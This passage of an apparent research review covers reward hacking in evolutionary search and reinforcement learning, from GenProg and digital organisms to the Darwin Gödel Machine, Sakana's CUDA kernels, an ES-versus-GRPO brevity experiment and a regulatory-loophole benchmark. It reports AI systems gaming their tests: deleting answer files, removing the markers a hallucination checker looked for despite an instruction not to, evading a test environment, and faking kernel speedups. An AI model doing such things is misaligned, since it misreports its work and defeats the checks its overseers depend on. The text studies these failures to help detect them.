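Only one of the six runs has scores high enough to have come from the blinking-platform bug, and its network failed to trigger the bug in 22 of its 30 games. The mean and spread in the table fit eight games of nearly a million points and 22 of a few thousand. The network's average was still more than 15 times that of the next best, so a method that maximizes the score would tend to keep the exploit even though it usually fails.

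The exploit is narrow because it depends on a bug in one game and on how that game starts. The idle moves did not disrupt every policy, since all three networks trained with the Salimans method got exactly the same score in all 30 games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues cite an argument that ES favours policies that tolerate changes to their parameters, because it scores noisy copies of them. But in their experiments, even the best policies in some games failed when the starting conditions changed, so tolerance of parameter noise does not make a policy, or an exploit, work broadly.

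The exploit is obvious in a list of results, where a score of nearly a million stands out, but someone who watched a single game would have had a 73% chance of seeing nothing unusual. The exploit would not have shown in the median score either.

### Programs, digital organisms and a simulated aircraft

GenProg is an evolutionary system that repairs faulty programs. A candidate program's fitness is the number of user-written tests it passes. Lehman and colleagues describe an evaluation in which the tests for a faulty sorting program checked whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. When another project limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time.

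In a third GenProg case, which involves credit more directly, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although manual inspection showed that they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the testing code gave full marks when the files were missing, so all the other programs got full marks too. Selection could no longer favour the program that deleted the files over those that only benefited from the deletion. Policy-level credit depends on each candidate's score reflecting its own behaviour, but here one candidate could change the environment they all shared.

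In all three cases, the researchers changed the fitness function or prohibited certain behaviours, and eventually obtained working repairs. Returning an empty list is a more general exploit than deleting the answers, because it passes any test that checks only the order of the output. Deleting the answers works only if programs can reach the files and the grader treats a missing file as a match.

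The researcher Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copy themselves, and he wanted to stop mutations from making them copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured the mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The surviving programs stopped copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly elsewhere.

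Ofria then used the same random inputs in the test as in the main environment, which helped but did not solve the problem. Certain tasks speed up copying, and some programs now performed them only some of the time. A program that performs such a task half the time has a 50% chance of passing as slow, and its descendants can still use the faster behaviour after the test. Ofria then tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and removed any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. He had noticed the exploit because he was also measuring copying rates outside the test.

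In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. He had expected the problem to be hard, so he looked for a mistake, first in the evolutionary algorithm and then in the physics simulator. The evolved controllers applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. It then gave the controllers a perfect score, because zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or pilot.

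### A score loop found by reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar exploit by an agent trained with reinforcement learning. CoastRunners is a boat-racing game where players earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had included it in a benchmark of racing games, assuming that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

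DeepMind (2020) explains the behaviour as a shaping problem, in which the points for targets were a bonus for progress that lacked the potential-based form, like the bonus in the bicycle experiment. OpenAI says that the score came from hitting the targets and that the game did not directly reward moving around the course. Either way, circling in the lagoon earned more than finishing the course normally could. Circling and finishing are therefore a reversed pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues.

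In both games, the agents repeatedly collected points from a source that the designers had not expected anyone to reuse. Maximizing the total score creates an incentive for such a loop, whether the method credits whole networks or single actions. OpenAI suggests learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. All three change the agent's objective without changing how credit is assigned.

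The comparison is weak evidence about whether the level of credit changes which loop an agent finds. OpenAI does not name the algorithm it used for the boat, so the exact form of credit is unknown. The Q*bert loop is also harder to reach, because the agent has to complete a level in a particular way before the bug gives it any points, while the boat collects points throughout its circle.

ES and reinforcement learning often train with different rules, even on the same game. Some reinforcement learning methods clip rewards to stop large ones from dominating, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not. They report that their agents therefore pursued high-value events, sometimes at the expense of the main objective. In Space Invaders, for example, the best agent hit every one of the bonus ships that occasionally appear. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also let training games continue after a lost life so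 that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. By their account, the enemy-baiting exploit depends on this rule because the agent gives up a life in each cycle. A reinforcement learning agent might therefore never bait enemies because its training games ended at the first death.

### Evolution with language models

In newer systems, a language model writes the altered programs, but selection still acts on each program as a whole. Unlike a search that adds random noise to parameters, a language model can read a program, guess what will raise its score and write the change in one step.

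*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves coding agents, which are programs that direct a language model to solve software tasks. The model's parameters stay fixed. The system keeps an archive of agents and picks parents mainly by their test scores, favoring those with few descendants. Each parent examines logs of its own performance, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. In the main experiment, the share of tasks solved on the software benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

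The exploit arose in a separate experiment on fabricated tool use. The language model sometimes wrote a convincing record of tests it had never run. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code insert markers whenever it really used a tool. A checker looked for these markers in the model's ordinary text, where they would show that the model was imitating a tool call. The best possible score was 2.

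After 150 rounds, one agent had legitimately reached a score of 1.67, using changes such as removing claimed tool results when no tool had run. Another got a perfect 2 after two modifications by removing the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. This left the checker with nothing to detect, but the underlying problem remained. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the researchers caught this because the archive records every change to every agent.

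The system hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of hacking was more frequent when agents could see the functions, though they give no counts. The comparison changed the information available to the search while credit stayed at the level of the whole program. Hiding the functions did not end the hacking, because the markers they relied on were still in the agents' own code.

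### Fast programs and faulty speed tests

A CUDA kernel is a small program that runs on an NVIDIA graphics processor. Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer evolves kernels to make them faster. A group of language models receives up to five earlier correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and proposes new ones. The system then tests the new kernels' output against a reference program and measures their speed. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that kernels matched or beat the reference on 186 of 250 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark. The median speedup on those tasks was 1.52 times, but some kernels appeared to be more than 50 times as fast.

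Outsiders soon found they could not reproduce the claimed speeds. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined the kernels and pointed to a memory exploit. Four days after the original report, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) carried an update in which the company admitted that the exploit had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a similar pattern, in which a kernel does nothing and the evaluation reads its output from reused memory.

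Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) later revised both the system and its tests in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. Their updated method achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. When they removed the tasks they judged flawed, the average fell to 1.49.

Some of this drop has causes other than reward hacking. The researchers removed more than 80 tasks, most because the reference program did unnecessary work. On a matrix multiplication, one kernel ran 51 times as fast as the reference because it avoided the reference's wasteful method. Its output was correct, but the speedup was mistaken for a sign of skilled optimization.

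Another kernel appeared to be 123 times as fast as its reference. The task ended with an operation that converts a list of numbers into proportions, but the list had only one entry, so the proportion was always 1. The kernel wrote the resulting constant without using the rest of the calculation. The printed code still contains the full loops for that calculation, so a reader skimming it could miss the shortcut, though a comment near the end describes it.

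The new benchmark varies the starting values and input sizes, so constants and memorized patterns are less likely to pass. Lange and colleagues also tested whether kernels tuned for one input size stayed fast on others. The kernels for two simple operations lost speed, but those for a larger block from an image-recognition network kept their advantage. The kernels were specialized because the system had measured their speed at only one size.

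Reinforcement learning has also produced exploits on the same benchmark. *Kevin* (2025) trained a language model on 180 KernelBench tasks, and the model sometimes copied the reference program instead of writing a kernel, so the researchers added strict rules against this. The models, checks and training set-ups differed too much between the two methods to link any one exploit to the level of credit assignment.

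### Missing rules and inherited exploits

More recent systems also produce programs that break rules the grader does not check. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve to write programs that shrink a language model's working memory. Each program was supposed to keep a limited number of entries, but the grader did not check the limit. In two of four early runs, programs kept too many entries and scored 95.6, the same as the uncompressed memory. The researchers added the check, repaired the programs and ran them again. In a later run, they discarded the final program as another case of reward hacking and reported one from 191 rounds earlier.

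AlphaEvolve, a program-evolution system from Google DeepMind, can produce more elaborate exploits. A user interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) described a program that defined a new kind of list and redefined its length. The AlphaEvolve team now has a language model look for common loopholes before a run starts. This check catches many, but new exploits still often appear once evolution begins.

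*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The paper reports unintentional reward hacking, and the evolved classifiers improved less on separate tests than they had during evolution. Ordinary overfitting, in which a program fits chance features of the data without exploiting a flaw in the grader, may also explain part of the gap.

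*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single hacked program with an inflated score can be selected as a parent so often that its exploit spreads to much of the population. Its system, Vesper, therefore has a second agent read every program that passes the tests, and it bars suspected hacks from becoming parents.

Selecting whole programs also passes on code that doesn't contribute to their success. Lehman and colleagues describe evolved programs full of junk code that researchers could delete without changing what the programs did. Junk code can protect a program's descendants, because random changes are less likely to hit code that matters. It also means that anyone looking for an exploit has more code to read.

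### Which exploits get reported

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on digital-evolution mailing lists for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. An exploit could appear in it only if somebody noticed it and thought it worth submitting, and the organizers then chose it.

A collection of the exploits researchers have noticed can show that evolution produces obvious exploits, but not what share of evolved exploits are obvious, because researchers may notice obvious ones more often than subtle ones. For example, if evolution produced 50 obvious exploits and 50 subtle ones, and researchers noticed 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, a complete collection of the noticed cases would contain 45 obvious exploits and 5 subtle ones. Obvious exploits would make up 90% of the collection but only half of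 all the exploits that evolved. These numbers are invented, but any difference in how often people notice the two kinds would skew the share.

Many of the known exploits were discovered because a result looked too good, so an exploit that raised a score by only 2% would probably have gone unnoticed. Feldt's controllers were nearly perfect immediately, the broken GenProg programs suddenly got perfect scores, and some of Sakana's kernels appeared to be 50 times as fast as the originals.

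The same bias makes the theory harder to test. By the earlier argument about noise, coarse credit should favour exploits with large and reliable effects. The recorded evolved exploits do tend to have large effects, but those are also the ones people notice. The anecdotes would look much the same if evolution had produced just as many small exploits. Comparing famous examples from evolution and reinforcement learning cannot remove the bias, because it affects both.

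Lehman and colleagues note that papers usually present only the final successful experiments, so exploits that researchers found and fixed along the way often go unrecorded. They suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them. A survey would recover some of these cases but miss the exploits that nobody noticed.

Systematic checks of ordinary results can find some of the remaining exploits. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed Sakana's published kernels on 59 problems. The researchers started with the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each problem. If they judged that it gamed the test or merely called existing library code, they rejected it and checked the next fastest. *Evo-Bench* (2026) evolves the software around a language model and has another model audit the complete record of every run,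 because searches for known suspicious patterns do not reliably catch hacks.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines thousands of attempts by agents that repeatedly improve code, and compares the scores available to the agents with results on separate tasks. It also counts the attempts without exploits, unlike a collection of anecdotes.

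## Training for short answers with evolution strategies and with GRPO

An experiment by Qiu and colleagues came close to a controlled comparison of policy-level and sequence-level credit, which the reports of evolved exploits did not. They trained the same language model with evolution strategies (ES) and with GRPO, using the same reward, which depended only on the length of the answer. GRPO sometimes learned to answer in nonsense symbols, while Qiu and colleagues report no reward hacking under ES. They attribute the difference to the way ES explores and to the kind of solution it favours. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test either, and the first has more to do with how a model picks its tokens than with credit assignment.

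### The brevity experiment

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with about seven billion parameters. Each question came with a shortest correct answer $s$, and the reward for a response $y$ was

$$R(y) = -\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{len}(y) - \mathrm{len}(s)\,\bigr| ,$$

where len counts characters. Training used only two questions. One asked for 3 + 5, with the answer "8". The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with the answer "No". The premises imply "Yes", which would lose one point for its extra letter.

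The formula scores a response by its length, regardless of its content. For 3 + 5, the responses "8", "7" and "#" all get the maximum score of 0. A nonsense answer therefore can't beat the best correct answer, but it does beat a longer correct one. "The answer is 8." scores −15, so switching from it to "#" raises the training reward but eliminates the true value. The two responses are a reversed pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues.

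Qiu and colleagues used 30 noisy copies of the model per ES update, with noise levels $\sigma$ of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.0015 and a learning rate of half the noise level. GRPO sampled 30 responses per question. Its KL penalty strength $\beta$ was 0 or one of ten values from 0.01 to 1, while ES had no KL penalty. The researchers ran each setting four times, with 1,000 updates per run, then sampled 20 responses to each of eight new questions, such as one asking for the capital of France.

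The table gives means and standard deviations across runs for the settings with a mean reward above 0.85. On the reward scale, 1 is the perfect length and 0 is 2,000 characters off. The fourth column converts the mean reward back into characters.

| Method | Setting | Reward | Average miss | KL divergence | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $\beta = 0$ | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 266 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | in some runs |
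| GRPO | $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 258 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | in some runs |
| GRPO | $\beta = 0.0167$ | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 178 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | none reported |
| GRPO | $\beta = 0.0464$ | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 238 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | none reported |
| ES | $\sigma = 0.001$ | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 222 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | none reported |
| ES | $\sigma = 0.0015$ | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 162 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | none reported |

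Qiu and colleagues left the hacked models out of these averages, so the first two rows cover only the GRPO runs that did not hack. They do not report how many did. A stronger KL penalty should lower the KL divergence, yet GRPO's average is lowest with no penalty. Excluding the hacked runs may help explain this, because it could have removed the largest values from the first two rows. Chance could also have produced the pattern, since each row has at most four runs and the spreads are wide.

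ES rewards vary far less from run to run than GRPO rewards. The best ES setting also has a higher mean reward than any GRPO setting, although it beats GRPO with $\beta = 0.0167$ by only 16 characters per answer.

Qiu and colleagues write that ES "did not exhibit any reward hacking", but *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a LessWrong post about the paper's September 2025 version, says that ES also produced "a couple of examples" of very short responses that failed to answer the question. A later revision of the paper adds more reinforcement learning baselines on a separate arithmetic task but keeps the same brevity set-up. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Qiu and colleagues claim "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking".

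The weaker claim fits the amount of data better, because the table covers eight ES runs. Even if each run had a 31% chance of hacking, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the eight would hack.

### Finding an exploit one token at a time

Qiu and colleagues' first explanation concerns exploration. GRPO samples every token at random, so every token is another chance to stumble on an exploit. If a particular symbol fools the grader and has a probability of 0.001 at each position, a response of 500 tokens contains it with probability

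$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39 .$$

The noisy copies in ES use greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable token, so a token with a probability of 0.001 appears only if the parameter noise makes it the most probable. If the leading token has a probability of 0.9, the noise has to change the ratio between the two probabilities by a factor of more than 900.

The 39% figure applies when one token anywhere in a response is enough to fool the grader. A stray symbol in the middle of a long answer doesn't shorten it, because the model also has to stop writing. If the symbol has to come first and the response has to end right after it, each response has at most a 0.1% chance of starting the exploit. However, a GRPO run with 30 responses to each of two questions over 1,000 updates produces 60,000 responses, and about 60 of them would begin with the symbol even if its probability never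 rose. GRPO would therefore probably still find the exploit, but later.

A single hacking response can have a large effect in GRPO. When one response in a group of $G$ beats the others and the others tie, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, regardless of the size of its lead. For a group of 30, that is +5.39, about twice the +2.65 for the earlier group of eight. ES standardizes its scores in the same way, so a lone hacking copy among 30 also gets +5.39. GRPO applies this number directly to the probability of the symbol, while ES uses it to weight the copy's noise in every parameter.

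This explanation depends on greedy decoding, but ES can also score its copies on sampled responses. If the explanation is right, ES should lead to more reward hacking with sampling than with greedy decoding, even though both versions assign credit at the policy level.

Parameter noise may also make some exploits easier to find. Each copy of the model keeps the same noise throughout a response and across all the questions, so a copy that tends to stop early will do so on all of them. Token sampling has to produce early stopping separately in each response before training can reinforce it.

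### Smoothing out narrow exploits

The second explanation concerns the smoothed objective of ES, the average reward of the noisy copies around a set of parameters,

$$F_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\bigl[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\bigr].$$

Qiu and colleagues argue that a hacked solution "usually does not have a high-quality solution distribution around it". If a small change to the parameters breaks an exploit, most of the noisy copies that ES averages over don't earn the exploit's reward, so ES is unlikely to move toward it.

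A model with a single parameter shows how this works. Suppose the reward has a bell-shaped peak of height $h$ and width $w$, so that at distance $x$ from the top it is $h\,e^{-x^2/2w^2}$. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ lowers the height of the peak to

$$\frac{h\,w}{\sqrt{w^2+s^2}} .$$

For example, an honest solution might have height 1 and width 1, a narrow exploit height 2 and width 0.1, and a broad exploit height 2 and width 1.

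| Peak | No noise | $s = 0.05$ | $s = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Narrow exploit | 2 | 1.79 | 0.39 |
| Broad exploit | 2 | 2.00 | 1.79 |

The honest peak ranks above the narrow exploit once the noise exceeds about 0.18, but the broad exploit ranks above the honest peak at both noise levels. Smoothing therefore selects against narrow peaks, whether honest or not, so it helps only if exploits are narrower than honest solutions.

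The effect can be much stronger with more parameters. If a peak is equally narrow in several independent directions, the noise shrinks it once for each direction. At $s = 0.05$, seven such directions lower the narrow exploit's peak to 0.92, while an honest peak of width 1 in all seven stays at 0.99. Even weak noise could then rule out an exploit that depends on many precise parameter values.

In the brevity task, the honest answer "8" and the exploit "#" get the same reward, so their peaks are equally high. Any amount of noise then favours the broader peak. ES might therefore converge on honest short answers in this task but still on an exploit in a task where cheating gets a higher reward than honest work.

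### Does ES follow a different gradient?

A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that ES just follows an estimate of the gradient of the expected reward, so at a high level it should behave much like reinforcement learning. This is the earlier shared-gradient argument applied to ES. OpenAI's *evolution strategies* likewise describes the method as equivalent to estimating the gradient by finite differences, which means changing the parameters slightly and measuring how the reward changes.

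*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) disputes this equivalence. Finite differences use tiny parameter changes to find the slope at one setting, whereas ES uses larger changes and improves the average reward over a region of settings. According to Qiu and colleagues, networks of nearly 167,000 parameters in the 2017 experiments were more robust to parameter noise when trained with ES than with finite differences.

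*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) replies that ES and finite differences become more alike as the number of parameters grows. In its proof, ES multiplies each noise vector by the reward of the noisy copy, while finite differences multiply it by that reward minus the reward of the unperturbed parameters. The resulting estimates differ by the unperturbed reward times the average noise vector, which shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows. Finite differences also divide by the length of each noise vector, but these lengths are almost the same when there are many parameters. With seven billion parameters, they typically vary by less than one part in 100,000.

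*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* shows that the two estimators agree when both use the same noise, so the smoothing remains. With $\sigma = 0.001$ and seven billion parameters, each noise vector has a length of about 84, and finite differences with steps that long also measure an average over a wide region. The proof therefore does not show that large steps lead to the same place as tiny ones.

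In the LessWrong discussion, a defender of the paper suggested that ES ends up in wider regions of high reward, then raised a problem with that idea. If one copy in a thousand hacks and scores 100 while the rest score 1, the update moves towards the hacking copy, which should make the hack easier to find next time. Under the rules Qiu and colleagues used, the update moves the parameters $\sqrt{N-1}/(2N)$ of the way towards a single high-scoring outlier among $N$ copies, or 1.6% for 1,000 copies and 9% for 30. One hacking copy moves the model only slightly, but the effect would add up if later copies also found the hack, which is more likely if a wide range of parameters produces it.

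The commenter eventually accepted that ES optimizes a smoothed objective when the noise isn't very small, but still doubted that this would reduce reward hacking in general. Neither the model nor the reward function distinguishes hacking from other behaviour, so there is no obvious reason for exploits to be more fragile than legitimate solutions.

Some exploits may well be less fragile, such as the one-word answer "Solution" in the run that Zhao and colleagues describe. Suppose parameter noise leaves each token unchanged with probability 0.999, and one changed token is enough to ruin a response. A one-word exploit then stays intact 99.9% of the time, compared with 82% for a genuine solution of 200 tokens. Smoothing would favour the exploit in a case like this, though the numbers are invented and real solutions can recover from a changed word. ES can also keep a fragile exploit that earns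 a high enough reward when it works, like the Q*bert score bug.

The commenter also proposed testing the second explanation directly by adding increasing amounts of noise to the parameters of models that hack and measuring how quickly the reward falls. The GRPO models that wrote nonsense symbols would be suitable. If their reward fell faster than that of the honest models, the result would support the explanation. Qiu and colleagues say that their account of smoothing still needs direct evidence.

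Their noise levels do not test the theory's prediction that hacking becomes more likely as the noise shrinks. The learning rate was always half the noise level, so the runs with less noise also took smaller steps. The lowest noise level, 0.0005, is missing from the table of high-reward settings. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) advises against very low noise because the search may overfit the observed rewards, and against very high noise because training may collapse.

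### How ES changes the rest of the model

Several studies from 2026 compare ES and GRPO on tasks with right and wrong answers. They test parts of the explanation, such as whether ES stays close to the original model, but none of them is an experiment on reward hacking.

Evolution strategies (ES) can move a model's parameters much farther than GRPO does. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with each method on four tasks in sequence, with GRPO's KL penalty turned off. The first task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After training on Countdown, the ES model was 87.3 units from its starting parameters and the GRPO model was 1.00 unit from them.

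Most of the ES movement is a random walk. Each update adds up noise from a limited number of copies, and in directions that don't affect the reward nothing corrects the error. After $T$ updates, the expected distance is about

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{T d}{N}} ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $d$ the number of parameters and $N$ the number of copies. For $\alpha = 0.00075$, 100 updates, four billion parameters and 30 copies, the formula gives 86.6, almost exactly the measured distance. A single noisy copy in that run is about 95 units from the centre, so after 100 updates the model had moved about as far as one copy does in the first round. On a simple linear model of the reward, less than one part in 100 million of the squared movement in each step lies along the gradient.

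Hoy and colleagues also averaged the ES and GRPO parameters in different proportions. Accuracy stayed near or above the level expected from the two endpoints. On these tasks, the two methods found solutions in the same connected region, and the large distance between them was mostly in directions that made little difference. A large distance between two solutions is therefore not evidence that one is broad and the other narrow, though this result does not rule out a narrow exploit elsewhere.

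Results differ on whether the random movement damages other abilities. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. The ES model had almost stopped improving on Countdown after about 200 updates, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. The GRPO model's HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. In Hoy and colleagues' four-task sequence, ES lost 3.7 percentage points on a general-knowledge test while GRPO gained 0.8. On an instruction-following test, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

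Ba and colleagues trained on larger datasets and found that ES generally preserved performance on other tasks, although it moved the model's parameters about 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. When they reset most of the smaller parameter changes to zero, performance on the trained task stayed broadly stable. They think Abdi and colleagues observed overfitting to a training set of 200 examples.

Forgetting can make reward hacking harder to detect, because a model that drifts at random can show a gap between training reward and an independent test without exploiting the reward. Forgetting is not itself reward hacking, since losing an unrelated ability earns no training reward. An independent test on the trained task would distinguish forgetting from hacking better than a general test such as HellaSwag.

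### Broader answers and rarer exploits

ES also seems to keep a wider range of answers. Ba and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. After training on school mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had these average scores, in percent, on six tests:

| Model | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.1 | 78.6 |
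| GRPO | 47.1 | 77.0 |
| ES | 45.9 | 80.4 |

GRPO raised the average score on single attempts, but the trained model solved fewer problems in 32 attempts than the original model did. ES generally improved both scores, with a smaller gain on single attempts, though it slightly lowered the single-attempt average of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 60.1% to 59.6%. Token choices became substantially less random during GRPO training, while their randomness stayed largely stable under ES.

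*Beyond the Best Guess*, from the same laboratory as the brevity experiment, reports the same pattern in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On school mathematics, ES typically matched reinforcement learning at two attempts and scored higher with more. For the largest models, the comparison uses reinforcement learning checkpoints published by other groups, so the training set-ups differed.

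These results fit the idea that GRPO concentrates on whatever earns reward first. If the first short responses are nonsense, GRPO may converge on nonsense, while ES may keep producing a mixture of responses. That could explain why GRPO's brevity runs varied so much and why only some of them hacked the reward.

A mixture isn't necessarily safer. If every response consists of symbols, a reviewer will see the exploit in the first one they read, but if only 5% do, a reviewer who reads 20 responses has a 36% chance of missing it. Broader coverage can also lead to more exploits when a user samples many responses and uses the flawed grader to choose the best. The pass@k studies count correct answers, so they can't show whether ES also preserves a wider range of exploits.

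### Low KL divergence as evidence

Qiu and colleagues use KL divergence as a proxy for how well a model has kept its original behaviour, and say it correlates strongly with question-answering performance. They report the brevity models' reward and KL divergence, but not the share of answers that were correct. The argument that the ES models were still answering properly therefore depends in large part on their low KL divergence.

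This is reasonable for nonsense symbols, because a low KL divergence from the original model is good evidence that the trained model hasn't learned to always write them. If a trained model always gives one response, its KL divergence from the original model, summed over that response, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the original model gave to the response. Suppose the original model answered "Paris" and nothing else 2% of the time, and wrote a certain string of symbols one time in a million. The KL divergence is then 3.9 for a model that always answers "Paris" and 13.8 for one that always writes the symbols.

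KL divergence can miss an exploit that the original model already produced often. For example, a grader might give full marks to any reply that opens with a compliment, and the original model might already open half its replies that way. If the model learns to do it every time, the KL divergence can be as low as 0.69, far less than for the honest change to "Paris". KL divergence measures how unusual the new behaviour is for the old model, so it is a poor way to detect exploits that look like ordinary text.

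The brevity results also show that a high KL divergence doesn't imply hacking. GRPO with $\beta = 0.0167$ had the highest average in the table, 1.591, and no reported hacks. ES with $\sigma = 0.0015$ averaged 0.813, close to the 0.861 of the GRPO runs that had no penalty and didn't hack.

The advantage of ES also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. After Countdown training, Hoy and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 0.21 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO on Countdown itself. When they went on to train on mathematics, the typical shift on chemistry questions was 0.31 under ES and 0.01 under GRPO. They conclude that ES does not always produce a low KL divergence. Qiu and colleagues measured only on eight short factual questions, much like the two used in training, so their figures are little evidence of how the models behave on other kinds of questions.

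### What else differed between the runs

The brevity experiment is a cleaner comparison than most because both methods used the same grader. But ES differed from GRPO in its smoothed objective, greedy decoding and step size as well as in its level of credit assignment, and any of these differences could explain why ES did not hack. At GRPO's two lowest learning rates, rewards stayed close to those of the original model. GRPO reached its highest rewards only with the highest learning rate and a weak penalty or none, the same settings in which some runs hacked.

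The quality of the GRPO baseline is also uncertain. Qiu and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached 16.8% accuracy on Countdown with ES and at most 14.5% with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues used the same ES implementation but a different GRPO library, and got 15.2% with ES and 37.6% with GRPO. A GRPO set-up that learns Countdown so much better might also hack more or less often when trained for brevity.

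Policy-level credit should be slower than GRPO to pick up exploits that are specific to one input, and should favour those that work on many, because ES gives each copy a single score for all the questions it answers, while GRPO compares responses to each question separately. In the runs of Hoy and colleagues, each copy's score covered 200 questions. With right-or-wrong rewards, an exploit that works on only one of them raises a copy's average by 0.005. If the copies' averages have a standard deviation of 0.02, that gain is a quarter of a standard deviation, and differences on the other 199 questions easily outweigh it. Under GRPO, the only response in a group of 30 to find the exploit gets an advantage of +5.39 on its question. An experiment with two training questions and an exploit that works on any question cannot show this effect.

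## Searching for loopholes in regulations

The brevity experiment gave both methods one simple flaw to exploit, whereas SocioHack, a benchmark from researchers at King's College London, Fudan University and the Alan Turing Institute, contains many flaws. The researchers compared reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search and two simpler methods in 72 simulated rule systems, and had a language model rate how specific the resulting exploits were. On rules taken from real regulations, exploits from reinforcement learning got higher specificity ratings than those from the evolutionary search. However, repeatedly prompting a model with frozen weights produced almost the same rating as reinforcement learning, so the weight updates probably did not cause the difference.

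### Rules, simulator and patches

Of the 72 systems, 32 reconstruct real regulations as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes. The later amendments serve as the answer key. In the airline system, for example, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. A flight from A to C with a stop at B can cost less than a flight from A to B, so a traveller bound for B can buy the ticket to C and get off at B. Airlines call this hidden-city ticketing and forbid it.

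Another 20 systems are fictional institutions that a language model wrote around planted loopholes. The last 20 move the same rules to fantasy worlds. One turns a hospital into a "restoration sanctum" (Clark, *Import AI 460*, 2026).

A round of the search has three steps:

1. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules, the points for each outcome and any patches so far. It then writes a strategy in ordinary prose.
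2. A second language model, Gemini-3-flash, simulates the institution. It translates the strategy into a set of allowed actions, works out the consequences from rules that the first model cannot see, and awards points. In a social media system, 1,000 views might earn 1 point and a suspended account might cost 100.
3. When a strategy exploits a loophole, a language model writes a new rule against it, and this patch joins the prompt for later rounds.

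The prompt lists what earns points but contains no instruction to look for loopholes. Clark finds the high scores "totally unsurprising" and describes the tasks as "capability evals with some dash of grey morality". The strategies still count as reward hacking, because the points are a proxy for the regulation's purpose. But a model that can read the scoring rules may find the gaps in them without any training, so exploits found after training are not necessarily a result of training.

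### Four methods with the same budget

Each method could generate the same number of strategies.

- **One-shot sampling** spends the whole budget in a single pass, with no patches.
- **Repeated prompting** shows the model the growing list of patches in every round and leaves its weights unchanged.
- **Evolution** has a language model combine and alter written strategies. It also leaves the weights unchanged, unlike the evolution strategies in the brevity experiment.
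- **Reinforcement learning** uses GRPO for ten rounds, with one score per response and no KL penalty.

Evolution and reinforcement learning each give one score to a complete written strategy here, so they assign credit at the same level, unlike the two methods in the brevity experiment. Evolution uses the score to select which texts to build on, while GRPO uses it to update the weights.

The table shows the results on the historical rules. Recall is the share of known loopholes that a method found, and precision is the share of its strategies that match a real amendment. The ratings run from 1 to 4, and the team gives none for one-shot sampling.

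| Method | Recall | Precision | Specificity | Feasibility | Severity |
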